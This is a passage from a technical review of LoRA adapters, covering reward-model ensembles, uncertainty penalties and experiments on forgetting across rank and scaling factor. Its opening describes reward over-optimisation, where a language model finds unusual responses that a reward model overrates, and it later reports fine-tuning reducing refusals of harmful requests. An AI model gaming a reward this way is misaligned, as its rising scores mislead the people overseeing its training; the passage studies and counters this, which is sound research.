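Reward ensembles instead train several adapters on the same preferences and treat disagreement among them as a warning that a score may be unreliable. Such warnings matter because of over-optimisation, in which a language model trains against a reward model for so long that its scores keep rising while its responses get worse, often because it has found unusual responses that the reward model overrates.

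Suppose five members score one response 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and another 0.5, 1.0, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.5. The second has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0, but its standard deviation is 1.52 compared with 0.06. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives 1.94 for the first response and 0.98 for the second, so the first now ranks higher.

Disagreement is informative only if the members can differ. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that random starting values alone left the members too similar. They therefore stacked the A matrices of all five members and added a training term that favours a high value of

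‖A‖* / ‖A‖F

The ratio is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values divided by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For five rank-1 adapters of equal size, it is 1 if they all respond to the same input direction and √5 (about 2.24) if their directions are orthogonal. Adapters with different input directions can still give the same scores, because the B matrices and later layers also affect the scores.

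On a dataset of helpful chatbot answers, one fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B model reached 68.5% accuracy, an ordinary LoRA ensemble reached 71.0%, and the diverse LoRA ensemble reached 72.0%. With a much smaller model on Reddit summaries, the three methods' accuracies were within 0.3 points. The diverse Llama 2 ensemble had trainable parameters equal to 1.25% of the model's total, whereas five separate reward models would need five full copies.

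Zhai and colleagues measured over-optimisation by using a larger reward model in place of human preferences, both to label the summary comparisons and later to evaluate the language model's responses. The language model still over-optimised when it trained on the diverse ensemble's average score alone. Adding a penalty for disagreement eliminated the problem in experiments with four random seeds, though the ensemble's own scores were lower. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the penalty may also discourage good but unfamiliar responses.

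*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used three ensemble members, each with its own adapter and scoring layer, and no training term to make them differ. The ensemble produced better responses than a single reward model, but penalizing disagreement by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation worked about as well as taking the average. The members may have been too alike for their disagreement to add much. The study judged responses with GPT-4 and didn't track a substitute for true preferences, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of studies that did.

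They also compared an ensemble of LoRA members with one whose members differed only in their scoring layers. On MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations, the LoRA ensemble led to an average score of 4.35 ± 0.12 and the scoring-layer ensemble to 4.20 ± 0.10, a gap that could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues found that LoRA worked poorly on a language model that had never predicted rewards, so they first trained the whole model on one preference dataset and then trained the adapters on a second dataset, labelled by people. This procedure is relevant to retention, but they didn't explore the connection. LoRA's poor performance without the first stage conflicts with Google's finding that LoRA nearly matches full fine-tuning. The learning rate may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues used 0.00005 for LoRA, a quarter of the best rate in Google's harmlessness experiments.

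The second stage adapts a working reward model, so retesting the ensemble on the first dataset would have shown how much accuracy it had lost there. The published results instead concern response quality, which could improve even if some of that accuracy had been lost.

### Refining the adapters on new responses

An ensemble that never changes can become less reliable as the language model learns to produce responses unlike those in the original comparisons. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, address this by updating the adapters. Their method, UGDA, works as follows:

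1. Train a LoRA ensemble on human preferences, then train a language model on its average score and save the responses produced along the way.
2. Keep the half of the responses on which the members disagree most.
3. From those, keep the half whose gradients suggest the greatest benefit to the language model, leaving a quarter of the original responses.
4. Ask GPT-4 or a person to rate each one from 1 to 5.
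5. Convert the ratings to each member's own scale, train the adapters to predict them and retrain the language model.

The conversion uses each member's existing distribution of rewards. A rating of 1 becomes the reward at the 20th percentile, a rating of 2 becomes the reward at the 40th, and so on, with a little random noise added. This keeps the new targets roughly within the range of rewards the member already produced.

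Here the adapters do change after their first round of training, so forgetting is possible again. The refinement loss includes only the newly rated responses, not the original preference pairs. Choosing responses on which the members disagree may reduce forgetting somewhat, because the update then concentrates on cases where the old reward was uncertain. But the adapter's correction applies to every input, so the update can still reverse the ranking of old pairs.

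Sun and colleagues report that refinement produces a better language model. This result supports the choice of new data but isn't evidence that the adapters retained the original preferences. A direct test would measure accuracy on held-out original pairs before and after step 5, at several ranks and effective scales.

### Adapting without changing any weights

A reward model can also adapt from examples of a person's choices included in its input. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer to infer a new person's preferences this way. The method uses no adapter, so there is no rank or α to set, and adding a person can't overwrite anyone else's preferences. However, the system must store each person's examples and supply them whenever it scores a response for that person.

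The researchers argue that choices alone aren't enough for this kind of adaptation. Suppose one person's reward gap between two responses is 1 and another's is 4. If we count a choice of the better response as +1 and the other as −1, their average choices are 0.46 and 0.96. The second person's preference is four times as strong, but their average choice is only about twice as large, so a model that multiplies the average choice by a fixed number can't estimate both gaps correctly.

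Their proof establishes this limitation only for a transformer with a single layer of linear attention. Ordinary logistic regression could recover both gaps from enough varied comparisons, so the choices can provide the necessary information. A more flexible transformer might learn to do the same.

They solve this by adding response times, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. In the standard decision-making model they use, the average choice divided by the average response time is exactly proportional to the reward gap.

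They tested the idea on simulated people whose preferences came from a different distribution than the training data. Without response times, the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, fell from 92.5% on familiar kinds of people to 69.4% on the new ones. With response times, it fell from 90.5% to 87.5%. In an experiment with 42 real people choosing between foods, accuracy for new people with 16 example choices was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. The researchers acknowledge that reliable response times may be hard to collect in practice.

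## Fine-tuning experiments that vary rank and measure forgetting

Outside reward modelling, several researchers have trained adapters at different ranks and then retested the models' earlier abilities. Higher ranks usually learned more and forgot more. Much of the extra forgetting seems to come with the extra learning, because the difference in forgetting often shrinks or disappears when researchers compare models that learned the new task equally well.

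### Learning less and forgetting less

The best-known experiments are in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), which trained Llama 2 7B, a general language model, on code and on mathematics. The instruction data were questions with answers, with 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary code or mathematical web pages. The paper compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and set α to twice the rank, so the effective scale was always 2.

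They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and with 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They measured retention as the model's average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. The table shows this average after instruction training on code.

| Method | 1 pass over the data | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes |
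|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 65.3% | 64.8% | 65.2% | 64.6% | 60.9% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 65.2% | 65.1% | 63.2% | 58.0% | 51.0% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 65.5% | 65.9% | 63.1% | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 59.5% | 57.9% | 51.2% | 44.6% | 41.4% |

Full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA at every stage. Among the adapters, rank made almost no difference for the first two passes but a large difference by the eighth. At the end, rank 256 was slightly ahead of rank 64, but it had trained at half the learning rate because the higher rate made it unstable. Biderman and colleagues trained one model per condition, so a gap of a point or less may be chance.

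LoRA's advantage was much smaller in mathematics. After 16 passes over the instruction data, the retained score was 59.6% at rank 16, 56.7% at rank 256 and 55.9% with full fine-tuning. After continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, full fine-tuning and rank 256 retained about the same amount (61.8% and 61.6%), but full fine-tuning solved 29.3% of the school problems and rank 256 only 20.2%. LoRA was most useful for preventing forgetting when the new data were least like the old, and no method caused much forgetting here, possibly because those web pages contain a lot of ordinary English.

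These experiments avoid one weakness of the robot comparison by Marta and colleagues, who used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues searched for a good rate for each method and found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times higher than full fine-tuning's. However, they chose the rates that gave the best learning, so a lower rate might have let full fine-tuning forget less while learning only slightly less.

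They also tried full fine-tuning with weight decay and with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. Neither reduced forgetting, whereas LoRA at rank 256 learned as much and forgot less. There was little reason to expect weight decay to help, because in full fine-tuning it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their original values. In LoRA it shrinks the correction, which pulls the model back towards its original state.

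A further experiment used a mixture of 326,000 conversations, mathematics problems and other tasks. After two passes, the results showed no benefit from LoRA and no effect of rank. Full fine-tuning had the highest retained score, 66.0%, compared with 64.9% to 65.3% for the three adapters. Only after six passes did higher ranks retain less, with scores of 65.7% at rank 16, 64.7% at rank 64, 62.9% at rank 256 and 62.1% for full fine-tuning.

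### A formula for forgetting

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) tried to predict forgetting from the amount of training. He fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B at six ranks from 8 to 256, with an effective scale of 1/√r. Each run lasted 260 steps, with 32 examples per step. The examples came either from OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers, or from news articles published after Llama 2 was trained.

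He measured forgetting against the original model's predictions instead of the correct answers. The fine-tuned model reads Wikipedia text, and its loss is high when it gives low probability to the word the original model would have predicted. This matters because accuracy can hide changes in a model's answers. In a small test, 200 steps of training on OpenOrca lowered accuracy on a set of science questions only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model changed its answer to 32.8% of the questions. Accuracy fell so little because newly correct answers offset most of the newly lost ones.

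Forgetting F turned out to be close to a straight-line function of the loss on the new data, L:

- **OpenOrca:** F = 2.05 − 1.73 L
- **News:** F = 3.13 − 1.06 L

The lines account for 94.5% and 97.4% of the variance across ranks and training steps. Reducing the new loss by 0.1 therefore increases forgetting by about 0.17 on OpenOrca and 0.11 on the news articles, regardless of rank.

Kalajdzievski also fitted forgetting to the number of trained parameters P and the number of steps N. With his constants for OpenOrca, the formula is

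F = 0.986 − 0.00347 × [(388,000/P)^0.0351 + (23.6/N)^0.147]^7.69

In this model, P is about 2.5 million times the rank. Going from rank 8 to rank 256 at 260 steps raises the predicted forgetting by 0.045, from 0.873 to 0.918. Doubling the number of steps from 130 to 260 at rank 8 raises it by 0.049. With the constants for the news articles, the increases are 0.045 and 0.041, respectively. By these fits, doubling the training steps increases forgetting about as much as raising the rank 32-fold.

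Kalajdzievski concludes that neither early stopping nor a smaller adapter avoids forgetting, because both also reduce learning. But his runs ended before the models began to overfit. In Biderman and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the rank-256 model's accuracy on the school problems peaked at 63.4% after eight passes and fell to 59.4% after 16, so stopping at the peak would not have reduced learning.

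Even at rank 8, fine-tuning made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. The original chat model refused 32 of 50, while the rank-8 model refused 24 after training on news and 16 after training on OpenOrca, although neither dataset was meant to change this behaviour. Because refusals come from safety training, a drop in refusals is closer to forgetting an old preference than a drop in common-sense test scores is.

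The straight line fit poorly for other ways of fine-tuning. When Kalajdzievski added full fine-tuning, much higher ranks, adapters on the attention layers alone and two methods without adapters, the line explained only 19% of the variance, while the formula with P and N explained 87%. The line underestimated forgetting for both methods without adapters, one of which trained 1.1 million parameters. Training few parameters therefore doesn't guarantee low forgetting for a given amount of learning.

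### Adapters merged after every task

If a robot's owner changes their mind more than once, an engineer could train an adapter for each change, merging each one into the reward model's weights before training the next. Soutif-Cormerais, Magistri and colleagues (2024) tested this procedure on image classifiers in *An Empirical Analysis of Forgetting in Pre-trained Models with Incremental Low-Rank Updates*.

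They began with a vision transformer (ViT) and a convolutional network (ResNet-50), both able to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They then trained each network to distinguish types of car, flower, aircraft and bird, in that order, and merged a new adapter after every task. The effective scale was 2 at every rank. The table gives averages over four runs, with forgetting in percentage points.

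| Rank | ViT, final accuracy | ViT, forgetting | ResNet, final accuracy | ResNet, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 8.4 | 51.6% | 25.0 |
| 2 | 70.2% | 9.7 | 51.7% | 24.7 |
| 4 | 68.3% | 12.6 | 50.8% | 26.5 |
| 6 | 67.3% | 14.2 | 51.5% | 26.0 |
| 16 | 62.1% | 20.8 | not tested | not tested |
| 32 | 56.3% | 27.9 | not tested | not tested |
| All weights in the same layers | 12.7% | 63.3 | 41.8% | 44.6 |

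Forgetting in the ViT more than tripled between rank 1 and rank 32, while in the ResNet it was high at every rank and barely changed. Training only a new output layer for each task, with no adapter, caused no forgetting. It gave a final accuracy of 60.0% in the ResNet, better than any adapter, and 62.4% in the ViT, better than the rank-32 adapter.

The collapse to 12.7% without a rank limit may be partly due to the learning rate. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues list a single rate, 0.001, for all their training, which may suit adapters but be too high for training the weights directly.

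They also trained a fresh linear classifier on the ViT's final internal representation. ImageNet accuracy was still 8.2 points below the original at rank 1 and 29.3 points below at rank 32, so the damage was in the representation itself. If a reward model were damaged this way, retraining its scoring layer wouldn't repair it.

The ViT mostly forgot ImageNet classes related to what it had just learned. It forgot "sports car" most after training on cars, and "airliner" most after training on aircraft. A reward model that behaved this way would lose its old judgements about drawers when it learned a new preference about drawers. Testing it on old pairs from unrelated situations could miss this forgetting. The ResNet showed no such pattern, and it is unclear which of the two a small robot reward network would resemble.

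Forgetting can also make later learning harder. When the researchers trained all the weights in the ViT's adapted layers on one task after another, the ViT reached 30.0% on aircraft, compared with 58.6% when training on aircraft started from the original model. A reward model that had degraded over several updates might similarly no longer learn new preferences well.

Merging adapters also weakens the limit that rank places on changes to the weights. Four merged adapters of rank 4 can produce a combined change of rank 16, and sixteen of rank 16 could alter a 256 × 256 layer of a robot reward model in every direction. To recover an earlier reward, the engineer needs a copy of every adapter merged since then.

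### Rank at equal learning

A model that hardly changes forgets little, so a fair test of rank compares models that have learned the same amount. Biderman and colleagues' experiment with continued pretraining on code comes closest to such a test, because all the adapters had the same learning rate and effective scale. The next table matches models by HumanEval score instead of training time.

| HumanEval level | Method | Training tokens | HumanEval | Retained score |
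|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 16% | LoRA, rank 16 | 20 billion | 16.2% | 63.5% |
| | LoRA, rank 64 | 4 billion | 15.7% | 63.9% |
| | LoRA, rank 256 | 4 billion | 15.9% | 63.6% |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.5 billion | 15.3% | 62.4% |
| About 20% | LoRA, rank 64 | 20 billion | 19.6% | 62.6% |
| | LoRA, rank 256 | 8 billion | 20.8% | 63.0% |
| | Full fine-tuning | 4 billion | 21.8% | 59.9% |

At each level, the adapters that reached it retained nearly the same amount regardless of rank. Lower ranks needed more training to reach the same level, and rank 16 never reached the second. The matches are approximate because there were only 164 problems.

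The instruction experiments also offer little support for low rank. After four passes over the code data, the retained scores at ranks 64 and 256 differed by no more than 0.1 points, but the rank-256 model solved 49.8% of the problems and the rank-64 model 41.7%. After four passes over the mathematics data, the two models had learned equally well (62.4% and 62.5%), and the rank-64 model retained 0.9 points more. The lower rank used twice the learning rate in both cases, so neither comparison isolates the effect of rank.

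Kalajdzievski's fitted formulas give a similar result. They imply that a rank-256 adapter needs a little over 100 steps to reach the loss that a rank-8 adapter reaches after 260. At those two points, the predicted forgetting differs by only 0.001 on OpenOrca and 0.006 on the news articles. This is partly because he based the form of the forgetting formula on the linear relation between forgetting and the new loss, though that relation was strong in the data.

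On code instructions, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both learned about the same amount. Rank 256 after four passes and full fine-tuning after eight had HumanEval scores of 49.8% and 49.7%, but retained scores of 63.1% and 44.6%. One possible reason is that even rank 256 is low compared with the rank of the change full fine-tuning makes. In one 4096 × 4096 matrix that Biderman and colleagues examined after continued pretraining, capturing 90% of the variance in that change took a rank of more than 1,500. Kalajdzievski found that LoRA at rank 2,500 learned and forgot about as much as full fine-tuning. Rank might therefore have an effect of its own over a wider range than most people use, even if choosing between 16 and 256 matters little. On mathematics, though, full fine-tuning often offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting, so a high-rank change isn't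 harmful in itself.

The merged adapters in the ViT are the main evidence on the other side. Rank 32 forgot 19.5 points more than rank 1, but adding the average forgetting back to the final accuracy suggests that it initially learned at most 5 points more. Extra learning alone is therefore unlikely to explain the extra forgetting.

Step size might explain the effect of rank on forgetting in the image experiment. By the √r estimate used for the robot adapters, the first step changes a layer about 5.7 times as much at rank 32 as at rank 1 if the effective scale and learning rate stay the same. Kalajdzievski's scale of 1/√r cancels that growth, and in his runs forgetting followed learning closely. But steps also grew with rank in Biderman and colleagues' continued pretraining, where no comparable effect appeared. This may be because their learning rate was a hundred times lower than the one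 for the ViT, although the models and optimisers also differed. Repeating the image experiment with a learning rate tuned separately for each rank would help settle this.

Overall, there is only weak evidence that rank has a separate effect on forgetting within LoRA's usual range. This is consistent with the CLIP experiment by Lu and colleagues, in which forgetting varied little from rank 4 upwards once they held update size constant. It also fits Steele's proposal, made on theoretical grounds, that forgetting is nearly independent of rank.

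### Less forgetting at the same rank

If rank were the main influence on forgetting, adapters of equal rank that had learned equally well should forget about the same amount. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) show that they need not, in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*. Their method, LaLoRA, discourages changes to the adapter weights that matter most for old tasks. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

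penalty = (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

Here wᵢ is an adapter weight and wᵢ⁰ is its starting value. Fᵢ is the squared gradient of the old tasks' loss with respect to that weight, so moving a weight with a large Fᵢ adds a larger penalty. The constant λ sets the penalty's overall strength. Since B starts at zero, the gradient for A is initially zero, so the penalty applies only to B. That is enough to protect the old model, because the adapter doesn't change the model while B is zero.

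Sliwa and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics at rank 16 and measured retention with the same three tests as Biderman and colleagues. They estimated F from a single small batch of each test's dataset. The table shows three settings that learned the new task about equally well, with results averaged over three seeds.

| Training at rank 16 | Accuracy on new task | Accuracy on old tasks |
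|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 24.8 ± 0.7% | 60.9 ± 0.9% |
| Equal penalty on every adapter weight | 24.8 ± 1.4% | 63.3 ± 0.4% |
| LaLoRA, λ = 100,000 | 24.9 ± 0.9% | 65.7 ± 0.3% |

LaLoRA retained 4.8 points more than ordinary LoRA at the same rank, with no loss of learning. About half of that gain came from discouraging change in general, and the rest from choosing which weights to protect.

Matching the rows on their final test scores makes LaLoRA look slightly better. When the researchers chose λ on separate validation data, the setting that favoured retention gained 4.0 points on the old tasks and lost 0.8 on the new one. The setting that favoured learning gained 2.6 points on the old tasks and 0.5 on the new one. LaLoRA also had an advantage because its old data came from the same datasets that were used to measure forgetting, although using just one of them also reduced forgetting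 on the other two.

They repeated the comparison at other ranks, including 1 and 64, and report that LaLoRA improved the trade-off across the range. This shows that the penalty's benefit doesn't depend on one particular rank, but not that a low rank could replace the penalty.

*RL's Razor* (2025) finds that divergence from the original model's outputs predicts how much a fine-tuned model forgets. On this view, rank affects forgetting only to the extent that it changes that divergence.

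### Conditions for applying this to reward models

None of these experiments trained a reward model, and four differences affect how far their results carry over.

**A reward model has a scalar output.** A language model can change its wording without changing its answers to a multiple-choice test. A reward model has less room for harmless change, since any uneven shift in its scores alters some margin between two responses. Kalajdzievski's measure is easy to adapt. If the original model gives probability p to one item of an old pair and the adapted model gives it q, the forgetting on that pair is

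−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Unlike pairwise accuracy, this measure detects a shrinking margin before the order flips. It also detects the problem in the science-question test, where new correct answers nearly offset new errors.

The pairwise Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as margins grow, so two adapters can rank the new pairs equally well even though one has made a much larger correction. A comparison that matches adapters on how much they have learned should therefore report margin size as well as accuracy.

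The pairwise loss would also complicate LaLoRA, which estimates F from squared gradients on labelled examples. These squared gradients are far larger when the label contradicts the old reward. At a margin of 3, a wrongly labelled pair would count about 400 times as much as a correctly labelled one with similar features, so the penalty could protect the weights that matter for the mislabelled pairs. Sampling the labels from the old reward model's probabilities would avoid this.

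**Preference datasets can be small and noisy.** Biderman and colleagues' smallest dataset had 73 million tokens, and Kalajdzievski's models saw each example once. The robot reward models learned from a few hundred noisy comparisons at most, so they are far more likely to overfit. A low rank could conceivably help them in a way that wouldn't show up in these larger experiments. Small datasets also make it hard to match models by how much they have learned. An accuracy of 75% measured on 200 held-out pairs has a standard error of 3 points, which is larger than most of the differences between ranks in language reward models.

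**Old and new labels may conflict.** Learning to program doesn't require a model to get worse at common-sense questions, so LaLoRA can look for changes that serve both. But no change can satisfy two preference labels that directly contradict each other. A retention experiment on reward models would need to score contradictory pairs separately from old preferences that the new owner still shares, such as closing the drawer.

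## Experiments that vary the scaling factor

In many of the rank comparisons so far, the effective scale or the learning rate changed along with the rank. A few researchers have varied α directly, mostly in language models, and found that adapters usually fit new data better with a larger α than usual. There is much less evidence on retention. The main result is that high-rank adapters forgot more with a small α, which seems to contradict the robot experiments, but the adapters with a small α probably also trained at a higher learning rate.

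### Four ways to set the scale

Engineers commonly set α to the rank, to twice the rank, or to a constant. Rank-stabilised LoRA also keeps α constant but divides it by √r instead of r. The table uses α = 16 for both rules that keep α constant.

| Rule | Effective scale | Rank 8 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = r | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| α = 2r | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Constant α, standard LoRA | 16/r | 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
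| Constant α, rank-stabilised LoRA | 16/√r | 5.7 | 2 | 1 |

Kalajdzievski proposed the rank-stabilised version in 2023 because a high-rank adapter's gradients can collapse in standard LoRA when α is constant. With plain gradient descent, the first change to the layer is −ηc²GAᵀA, where c is the effective scale. AᵀA is a sum of r terms and on average grows in proportion to r, so with c = α/r the change shrinks as 1/r. A rank-256 adapter therefore initially changes the layer 32 times more slowly than a rank-8 adapter. With c = α/√r, the rank cancels out and both adapters start at the same speed.

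The slowdown is milder with Adam, which moves each entry of B by about the learning rate however small its gradient is. By the √r estimate used for the robot adapters, the typical first change to a weight is 5.7 times smaller at rank 256 than at rank 8 if α is constant, and 5.7 times larger if α = r or α = 2r. In rank-stabilised LoRA, the change is the same size at both ranks.

### Why α is not a second learning rate

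Hu and colleagues saw little reason to tune both α and the learning rate. But the two settings have different effects, because LoRA changes two matrices at once. If a training step adds ΔB to B and ΔA to A, the adapter's contribution to the layer changes by

c(ΔB·A + B·ΔA) + c·ΔB·ΔA

*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) calls the first part the signal and the second the drift. For a small step, the signal moves the layer in a direction that lowers the loss. The drift arises because both matrices change at once, and it can raise or lower the loss. With Adam, ΔA and ΔB are each proportional to the learning rate η, so the signal grows as αη and the drift as αη².

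Suppose B and A are single numbers, 0.1 and 0.5, the effective scale is 1, and a step adds 0.01 to both B and A. The signal is 0.006, which is 60 times the drift of 0.0001. Raising the learning rate 16-fold gives a signal of 0.096, which is less than four times the drift of 0.0256. Raising α 16-fold instead gives the same signal, but the drift is only 0.0016.

The layer depends only on the product cBA, so a 16-fold increase in c can be split into 4-fold increases in B and A. Under Adam without weight decay, raising α 16-fold is therefore exactly equivalent to raising both the learning rate and the initial values of A 4-fold. Raising the learning rate alone leaves the initial values of A unchanged, so training replaces A's random starting directions sooner.

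### Larger α and better fit

*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* trained Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The training data were 100,000 examples from Tulu 3, a collection of instructions with answers, and 10,000 from OpenThoughts, a collection of long reasoning texts. Each model saw its data once. On Tulu 3, the paper varied α and the learning rate at several ranks and measured the loss on held-out examples from the same dataset.

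As α rose, the best learning rate fell and the lowest achievable loss improved. They then fixed the learning rate at a value suited to full fine-tuning, 0.00001 or 0.00002, and looked for the best α at each rank. It followed

α ≈ C√r

with C = 256 for the smaller model on Tulu 3, 512 for the larger one, and 1,024 for both on OpenThoughts. This is the same as rank-stabilised LoRA with α set to C. At rank 16 and C = 256, α is 1,024 and the effective scale is 64, compared with the usual 1 or 2.

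The square-root relationship is less certain than the need for a large α. The researchers fixed the exponent at 0.5 when they fitted the formula, and estimated only C. The best α did grow more slowly than rank, but the fit doesn't show that 0.5 describes the growth better than an exponent such as 0.3 or 0.7.

They also give a theoretical reason for the square root. At the start of training, the loss curves much less sharply with respect to the adapter's weights than with respect to the full weight matrix. The ratio of the two curvatures is, on average, α²σ²/r, where σ is the standard deviation of A's initial entries. Setting this ratio to 1 gives α = √r/σ, which is about 111√r for a layer with 4,096 inputs and the usual initial values. The best values in the sweeps were at least twice as large. They suggest this is because the formula matches average curvature, whereas stability depends on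 the direction in which the loss curves most sharply.

The formula gives a much smaller α for a robot reward model. A layer with 256 inputs and a rank-16 adapter needs an α of about 111, or an effective scale of 6.9. Marta and colleagues used an effective scale of only 1, which is another sign that their adapters trained more gently than the full network.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on mathematics and tested it on the GSM8K school problems to measure how much better a large α is than a well-chosen learning rate.

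| Settings | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|
| α = r, learning rate 0.00002 | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| α = r, best learning rate | 54.3% | 58.8% |
| α from the formula, learning rate 0.00002 | 47.6% | 53.2% |
| Best α, learning rate 0.00002 | 55.3% | 60.0% |

Full fine-tuning reached 60.3%. Tuning either α or the learning rate closed most of the gap, and tuning α scored only about one point higher, less than the standard error of a single score on this test. The advantage of α was also small or absent on most of the other four benchmarks, although it reached about 5 points on the small HumanEval test. The sweeps used one run per setting, with the best value picked separately for each benchmark.

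A large α can also make training fail. A small model trained with 7.5 times the recommended α fell to about 51% on a two-way sentiment task in GLUE, close to guessing. *Improving LoRA in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes similar instability when several parties train a model without sharing their data. In earlier experiments cited there, a larger α improved results on harder tasks, but they varied much more from run to run.

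None of the sweeps measured forgetting. The closest result comes from a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model that learned to retrieve matching images and texts. On 16 datasets that it hadn't trained on, it scored 54.7 with an effective scale of 64, 52.1 with ordinary LoRA and 50.3 with full fine-tuning. A large α therefore doesn't have to narrow what a model can do. These scores show how well the model generalised, but measuring retention would also require its scores before training.

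### Learning rates for different ranks

Someone who changes the rank can keep using one of the usual rules for α and adjust the learning rate instead. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) derived how large that adjustment should be by looking for the learning rate at which the adapter's effect on a layer's output neither explodes nor vanishes as the layer's width and the rank grow.

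| Rule for α | Best learning rate proportional to | Change from rank 16 to rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| α = r or α = 2r | 1/√r | Divide by 4 |
| Rank-stabilised LoRA | 1/r^¼ | Divide by 2 |
| Constant α, standard LoRA | Does not depend on r | None |

The last row seems to conflict with the slowdown at constant α because Chen and colleagues studied the layer's response to the example it is training on, not the typical change to a weight. Training pushes all r terms of BA to help with that example, so their combined effect grows in proportion to r, which offsets the division by r. On an unrelated input, the terms partly cancel one another and their sum grows only as √r. Real training data contain many different examples, so the actual effect of rank probably falls between these two cases.

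The theory reduces Adam's update to its sign and trains one adapter on one example at a time. The experiments were much broader, covering language, vision, image generation and reinforcement learning, with learning rates spaced by factors of two. At a fixed effective scale, the best learning rate fell as rank rose. At constant α, it usually stayed within a factor of two, although rank 4 tended to favour a slightly lower rate than higher ranks did, which suggests that constant α holds back high-rank adapters a little.

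If Google's language reward models kept a constant effective scale, then according to the first row, their best learning rate should fall 4-fold between ranks 1 and 16. Sidahmed and colleagues found a fall close to that.

The two papers from 2026 partly disagree about how α should change with rank when the learning rate is fixed. The theory of Chen and colleagues implies the same α at every rank, while *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* reports that the best α grows roughly as √r. Both results are evidence against making α proportional to the rank without also lowering the learning rate.

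*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, offers a simpler rule of thumb, that LoRA needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does. Biderman and colleagues found roughly similar ratios, as did Google's team. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* reproduces the tenfold gap at α = 16 but attributes it to α being too small, because the gap closes as α grows.

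The gap also depends on which matrix starts at zero. Chen and colleagues reversed the usual choice by giving B random values and setting A to zero, with an effective scale of 1. In most of their models, the best learning rate at every rank was then about the same as for full fine-tuning. This initialization would have suited the robot experiments, which used one learning rate for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Like the α sweeps, these experiments measured how well models learned but not what they forgot.

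### Intruder dimensions

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence on α and retention. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, to compare weight matrices before and after training. Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along one direction, multiplies it by a number called its singular value, and outputs the result along one output direction. The pieces with the largest singular values have the most influence on the layer.

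After full fine-tuning, the strongest output directions closely matched those of the original matrix, but after LoRA, some of the strongest directions resembled none of the original ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these unmatched directions intruder dimensions. They count how many of the ten strongest directions in each trained matrix have a cosine similarity below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5, with every original direction.

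A new direction can differ from all the original ones, even though together they span the whole space, because it can be spread evenly across them. In a space of 768 dimensions, it can have a similarity of only 0.036 with each.

The researchers trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks and examined the Llama 2 7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics. Intruders appeared at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa and up to at least 256 in Llama. They were almost absent after full fine-tuning and in a Llama model with a rank-2,048 adapter.

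Shuttleworth and colleagues first linked intruders to forgetting by training RoBERTa at rank 8 with several learning rates. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on text like its original training data. Higher learning rates produced more intruders and more forgetting, and the two were strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.97). At the highest rates, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. Accuracy on the new task was not clearly related to the number of intruders.

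This correlation could arise because a higher learning rate causes both, so the researchers changed the intruders directly. In each matrix of a trained model, they multiplied the strongest intruder by a factor λ and left everything else unchanged.

| Model and new task | Rank | λ | Change in new-task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
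| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | 0.3 | −8.3% | −14.5% |
| Llama 2, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama 2, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama 2, code | 64 | 0.7 | +0.3% | −4.3% |

Shrinking intruders reduced forgetting in every case, often with little loss of accuracy. The large losses came at low ranks with small values of λ, probably because a low-rank adapter has few other directions in which to store what it learned.

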